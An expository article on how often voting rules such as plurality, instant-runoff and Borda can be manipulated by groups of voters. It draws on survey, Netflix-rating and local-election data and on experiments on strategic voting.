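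In an example from Nokia's *Designing fair elections for intelligent agents*, an article about voting among software agents, 45 of 100 voters have the ranking abc, 40 have bca and 15 have cba. Under plurality, a wins. If six of c's supporters put b first, b wins by 46 to 45, and all six prefer b to a. The profile is therefore manipulable, whether or not those voters know enough to vote this way or actually do so.

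Whether a supporter of c expects to gain by voting for b depends on what they believe before the election. They have reason to switch if they expect a close race between a and b, but not if a misleading poll shows c level with a. The number of voters who actually misreport is separate from both whether the profile is manipulable and whether voters expect to gain. If only four of c's supporters switch to b, four voters have misreported their preferences and a still wins.

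The last number also differs from the number of voters who think strategically. If everyone expects a race between a and b, the 85 voters who put one of those two first have no reason to misreport. Even if all 100 voters worked out their best ballot, at most 15 would misreport.

### Surveys about politicians

In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (2015), Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman built elections from surveys in which people rated politicians. Their main source was the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly survey of German voters. They used 610 surveys from 1977 to 2008, with a median of 1,012 respondents each. For every trio of politicians in a survey, they made a three-candidate election from the respondents who had rated all three, which produced 126,637 elections.

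For each election and each rule, the researchers found the candidate who would win if everyone voted honestly. They then checked whether either of the two losing candidates could be elected if the voters who preferred that candidate to the winner changed their ballots in any way. Trying every combination of ballots would have taken too long, so they wrote algorithms for particular rules and types of rule.

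The table shows the share of these elections that some group could manipulate. The last column gives each rule's threshold in the perturbed culture. When the degree of agreement is above this threshold, groups can almost never manipulate a large election.

| Rule | Manipulable elections | Threshold with three alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff, two-round runoff | 2.0% | 0% |
| Maximin | 15.4% | 14.3% |
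| Nanson | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| Baldwin | 15.6% | 14.3% |
| Plurality | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Black | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| Coombs | 34.3% | 25.0% |
| Borda | 37.7% | 25.0% |
| Antiplurality | 44.9% | 100% |

The two columns measure different things, so the similar figures for maximin are a coincidence, but the order of the rules is not. Wherever one rule has a higher threshold than another, groups could also manipulate it in more of the German elections. The thresholds do not explain the differences between rules with the same threshold, such as plurality and maximin.

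The number of elections makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because every set of three politicians in a survey counts as an election, and all the elections from one survey share respondents. A survey that covered four politicians supplied four elections, while one that covered 21 supplied 1,330. The three politicians also need not have stood against each other. Green-Armytage and colleagues built another 847 elections from American surveys in ten presidential election years. Across the 54 rules they tested, the correlation between the German and American results was 0.99, so the results do not depend on German politics.

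They also compared the German results with those from random models, and found a correlation of 0.98 for impartial anonymous culture but only 0.57 for impartial culture. With 99 voters, impartial culture made many of the rules manipulable almost every time, so their rates hardly differed. This is a more serious defect than overstating every rate, because a model that only overstated the rates could still show which rules are harder to manipulate.

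Some of the differences in the table come from whether a rule elects the Condorcet winner. Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that adding this requirement to almost any familiar rule never gives groups a new opportunity to manipulate. Their proof covers every rule under which a majority can elect any alternative by coordinating its ballots. Suppose a wins under such a rule and no group can manipulate the result. Then no majority prefers another alternative b to a, since that majority could have elected b. So a also wins under the modified rule. The voters who prefer b to a are not a majority and already rank b above a, so they cannot make b look like a Condorcet winner. They could therefore elect b only through the original rule, which by assumption they cannot manipulate.

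In the German data, the requirement reduced the manipulable share from 37.7 to 23.1 per cent for Borda and from 22.5 to 20.0 per cent for plurality, but made no difference for instant-runoff voting. Adding the requirement to Borda produces Black's rule. The proof does not cover antiplurality, because even a coordinated majority cannot always elect its choice under it, but antiplurality's manipulable share still fell from 44.9 to 13.9 per cent.

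Green-Armytage and colleagues also measured how often each rule elected the candidate with the highest total rating when everyone voted honestly, since resistance to manipulation would be less attractive if it meant electing worse candidates. Borda did so in 95.4 per cent of the German elections, instant-runoff voting in 94.5 per cent and plurality in 90.3 per cent. Random dictatorship, which nobody can manipulate, did so in only 51.8 per cent. A rule that adds up the ratings always elects the highest-rated candidate if voters are honest, but groups of voters could manipulate it in 82 per cent of the elections.

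### Film ratings and local elections

Surveys with three candidates do not show what happens with real ballots and more candidates. *Social Choice Observed* (1984), an early study of real ballots by John Chamberlin, Jerry Cohen and Clyde Coombs, covered five presidential elections of the American Psychological Association. De Panafieu and colleagues include it among the empirical studies that found instant-runoff voting to be one of the rules most resistant to manipulation by groups of voters. However, five elections are too few to estimate how often manipulation is possible.

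Durand uses two much larger datasets. One contains 2,243 profiles from the film-rating service Netflix, with 3 to 11 films as the alternatives and 1,000 to 91,880 users as the voters. The other, collected by the organisation FairVote, contains the ballots from 162 American elections that used instant-runoff voting to fill offices such as mayor, sheriff and city council member. These elections had 3 to 11 candidates and 1,560 to 299,107 voters.

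Neither source contains complete rankings. A user who rates 11 films from one to five stars must give at least three of them the same rating, and many voters in the FairVote elections ranked only some of the candidates. Durand puts the tied or missing alternatives in a random order. To reduce the effect of chance, he does this five times for each Netflix profile and 62 times for each FairVote election, which produces 11,215 Netflix profiles and 10,044 FairVote profiles.

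Putting equally rated films in random order probably raises the rates. If 200 users gave the winning film and a rival the same rating, about 100 of them would count as preferring the rival, and so as potential manipulators, although they may not care which of the two wins.

Durand's software then looks for a group of voters that could change the winner. For some rules an exact search would take too long, so the software marks a profile as undecided if it can neither find a successful manipulation nor prove that none exists. The undecided share was negligible for most rules and reached about 5 per cent for Dodgson's.

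Durand reports that no group of any size could manipulate instant-runoff voting in 95.9 per cent of the Netflix profiles and 96.3 per cent of the FairVote profiles. The remaining 3.7 per cent of the FairVote profiles is about six of the 162 elections. Even with many alternatives, groups could manipulate the rule in fewer than 12 per cent of the Netflix profiles, compared with a limiting rate of 88 per cent for ten alternatives under impartial culture.

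Most of this resistance comes from Super Condorcet Winners, which are alternatives that get more than an average share of first places against every set of rivals. There was such a winner in 94.1 per cent of the Netflix profiles and 96.2 per cent of the FairVote profiles. Majority cycles, which Guilbaud and many later researchers studied, hardly ever occurred, and a Condorcet winner existed in 99.3 per cent of the Netflix profiles and 99.98 per cent of the FairVote profiles.

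Other rules were far easier to manipulate on the film ratings. According to Nokia, which summarises an earlier analysis by Durand, groups could manipulate the two-round runoff in more than 40 per cent of the Netflix profiles and plurality in more than 80 per cent. About a third of the profiles have three alternatives, where the two-round runoff is as hard to manipulate as instant-runoff voting, so its rate in the other profiles must be above 50 per cent.

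Rates were generally lower in the FairVote elections. One reason is that 37 per cent of those profiles have a candidate ranked first by more than half of the voters, compared with 5 per cent of the Netflix profiles. No group can defeat such a candidate under plurality or instant-runoff voting, so plurality's rate in the FairVote data cannot be above 63 per cent. Because the share of elections that groups can manipulate depends heavily on the data source, no single figure for plurality would be meaningful.

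All these figures cover manipulation by groups of any size, so plurality's high rate in the Netflix data is consistent with its very low rate for single voters in large electorates.

### How well the perturbed culture predicts the order

The perturbed culture is too simple to describe real voters, but Durand tested whether its thresholds still rank the rules correctly. For profiles with five alternatives, he ranked the rules by threshold and by the share of profiles that groups could manipulate, treating differences of less than one percentage point as ties. The two rankings agreed closely in both datasets. The thresholds depend only on the number of alternatives, so he did not have to fit any parameters to the data.

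The model also predicted which rules would have similar rates. In profiles with at least five alternatives, the rates for maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Young's rule were within half a percentage point of one another in each dataset. The rates for Baldwin's, Nanson's and Kemeny's rules were also that close to one another.

Under the maximin family of rules, most of the profiles that no group could manipulate have a "pair-safe" alternative. An alternative a is pair-safe if, for any rivals d and e, more voters honestly prefer a to both of them than prefer d to a. No group can then hide enough of a's support to elect d, as in the perturbed culture when agreement is above the threshold. In both datasets, the share of profiles that groups could manipulate under these rules was close to the share with no pair-safe alternative.

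The predictions about longer lists of alternatives mostly held too. The two-round runoff was predicted to match the maximin family in manipulability at nine alternatives, and in the Netflix data it did so between seven and eight. Also as predicted, Borda started out as easy to manipulate as Black's rule and became much easier as alternatives were added.

The model failed for rules that depend on last-place votes. The Kim–Roush rule repeatedly removes every alternative with more last-place votes than average. Its threshold with three alternatives is a third of antiplurality's, but the two rules had almost the same manipulability rates in practice. With few alternatives, both were less manipulable relative to other rules than the model predicts, and Coombs's rule was consistently more manipulable.

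Bucklin's rule also didn't match the predictions. It counts how many voters rank each alternative first, then how many rank it first or second, and so on until some alternative has a majority. Groups could manipulate it more often than predicted when there were three alternatives and less often when there were more than three.

Durand traces these failures to the shared ranking, which gives the favourite an advantage in last places over only one of its rivals. It also gives all its second places to one alternative, which distorts Bucklin's count. In a real election, voters would presumably rank a popular candidate last less often than most others, and its supporters would have different second choices. The thresholds are therefore a good guide to rules that depend on first places or head-to-head contests, but not to rules that depend heavily on other positions.

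### Ballots that may already be strategic

These studies treat each recorded ranking as honest, but some voters in the FairVote elections may have voted strategically, and a successful manipulation can make a profile look immune to manipulation.

Nokia's article has another example with 100 voters, in which 45 have the ranking abc, 40 have bca and 15 have cab. Instant-runoff voting eliminates c, and a then beats b by 60 to 40. The 40 supporters of b can get a result they prefer by putting c first, which gives c a majority of 55. If they do, a researcher who assumes the recorded ballots are sincere will see c's majority and conclude that no group could have manipulated the election. Successful manipulation of this kind would make the measured rate too low.

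Film ratings avoid this problem because users have no election to win. In *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith derived several million elections from Netflix ratings. They argued that users, unlike random survey respondents, have a reason to be honest, because honest ratings help the service recommend films they will like. Green-Armytage and colleagues give a weaker defence of surveys, that respondents had no obvious reason to lie. Neither argument shows that people rank films as they would rank candidates for office. The rules fall in a similar order in the film ratings and the political ballots, which is better evidence that the comparison between rules does not depend on one source.

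### Voters who do not know the result

Voters have to choose their ballots before the count, so they cannot use a profitable lie that becomes visible only afterwards. In *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, Eggers and Nowacki summarise a study they published in 2024 that accounts for voters' uncertainty about the result. They define a rule's susceptibility to strategic voting as a voter's expected benefit from always casting the ballot that is best given their beliefs, rather than the honest one.

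They started with the preferences of about 220,000 voters in 160 election surveys. For each voter, they calculated whether another ballot had a higher expected utility than the honest one, and by how much. They repeated this under different assumptions about how accurately voters could predict the result and how many other voters were strategic, then averaged the results across the surveys.

When voters could predict the result fairly precisely and few others voted strategically, the average benefit of strategic voting was about five times as large under plurality as under instant-runoff voting. The gap widened when voters were less certain or more of them voted strategically. The main conclusions also held when Eggers and Nowacki allowed the voting rule to affect voters' preferences or the number of parties.

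When predictions were precise and everyone else was honest, a larger proportion of voters, on average, could gain by lying under instant-runoff voting than under plurality, but each gained less. The average gain over all voters can therefore still be higher under plurality. For example, if 30 per cent of voters could gain one unit each under plurality and 40 per cent could gain 0.15 units each under instant-runoff voting, the averages would be 0.3 and 0.06, a ratio of five to one.

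Such a reason can arise in an election with 100 voters. Suppose c has 40 first places and a and b have 30 each. All of a's supporters rank the alternatives abc, while b's are evenly split over their second choice. If ties eliminate the alphabetically last alternative, b is eliminated and c beats a by 55 to 45. If one of a's supporters puts b first instead, a is eliminated and b beats c by 60 to 40. The lie works because b is a stronger opponent for c than a is. But a voter needs to foresee both a close contest for second place and the result of each possible final. Eggers and Nowacki found that opportunities to manipulate instant-runoff voting tended to disappear when voters' predictions became less precise or other voters became more strategic.

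Gabriel Carroll found that instant-runoff voting is more susceptible than plurality. His result and Eggers and Nowacki's can both hold, because a rule can have a worse extreme case and still give most voters less to gain from lying. Both measures use expected utility, but Carroll looked for the beliefs that make lying most attractive, while Eggers and Nowacki averaged over preferences from real surveys. The average is more informative for a reformer choosing between these two rules for ordinary elections, provided that the surveys resemble those elections.

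### What voters do

Political scientists usually reserve "strategic voting" for actual behaviour. *Voter Beliefs and Strategic Voting in Two-Round Elections* describes it as voting for a candidate or party other than one's first choice to have more influence on the result. Ballots alone cannot show how common this is, because an insincere vote for a candidate looks the same as a sincere one. Researchers need independent evidence of what each voter wanted.

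Experimenters can give voters a known ranking of the candidates by paying them according to who wins. In *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (2010), Karine Van der Straeten, Jean-François Laslier, Nicolas Sauger and André Blais assigned subjects and candidates positions on a line and paid each subject more the closer the winner was to the subject's position. Because they knew each subject's true ranking, they could compare the votes with how subjects would vote if they maximized their expected payment, voted sincerely, or followed a simple rule of thumb.

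Strategic calculation predicted subjects' votes well under plurality and approval voting, where a subject mainly needs to know which candidates are in contention. It predicted them poorly in two-round elections, where subjects seemed to rely on rules of thumb. Under instant-runoff voting, subjects tended to vote sincerely.

De Panafieu and colleagues take the experiment as evidence that the effort of working out a profitable ballot can deter people from manipulating instant-runoff voting. This protection does not depend on computational hardness, since a person in a polling booth may not attempt even a calculation that is easy for a computer. It would be weaker if the voters were software agents, which will probably be able to work out complex strategies, according to Nokia's article.

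The experiment also shows why the rate of misreporting is not a reliable measure of the rate of manipulable profiles. People may vote honestly under instant-runoff voting because they have nothing to gain by lying, or because they cannot see what they would gain. The recorded ballots suggest that voters have nothing to gain in most elections, and the laboratory results suggest that in some of the others, failing to see the gain can keep them honest.
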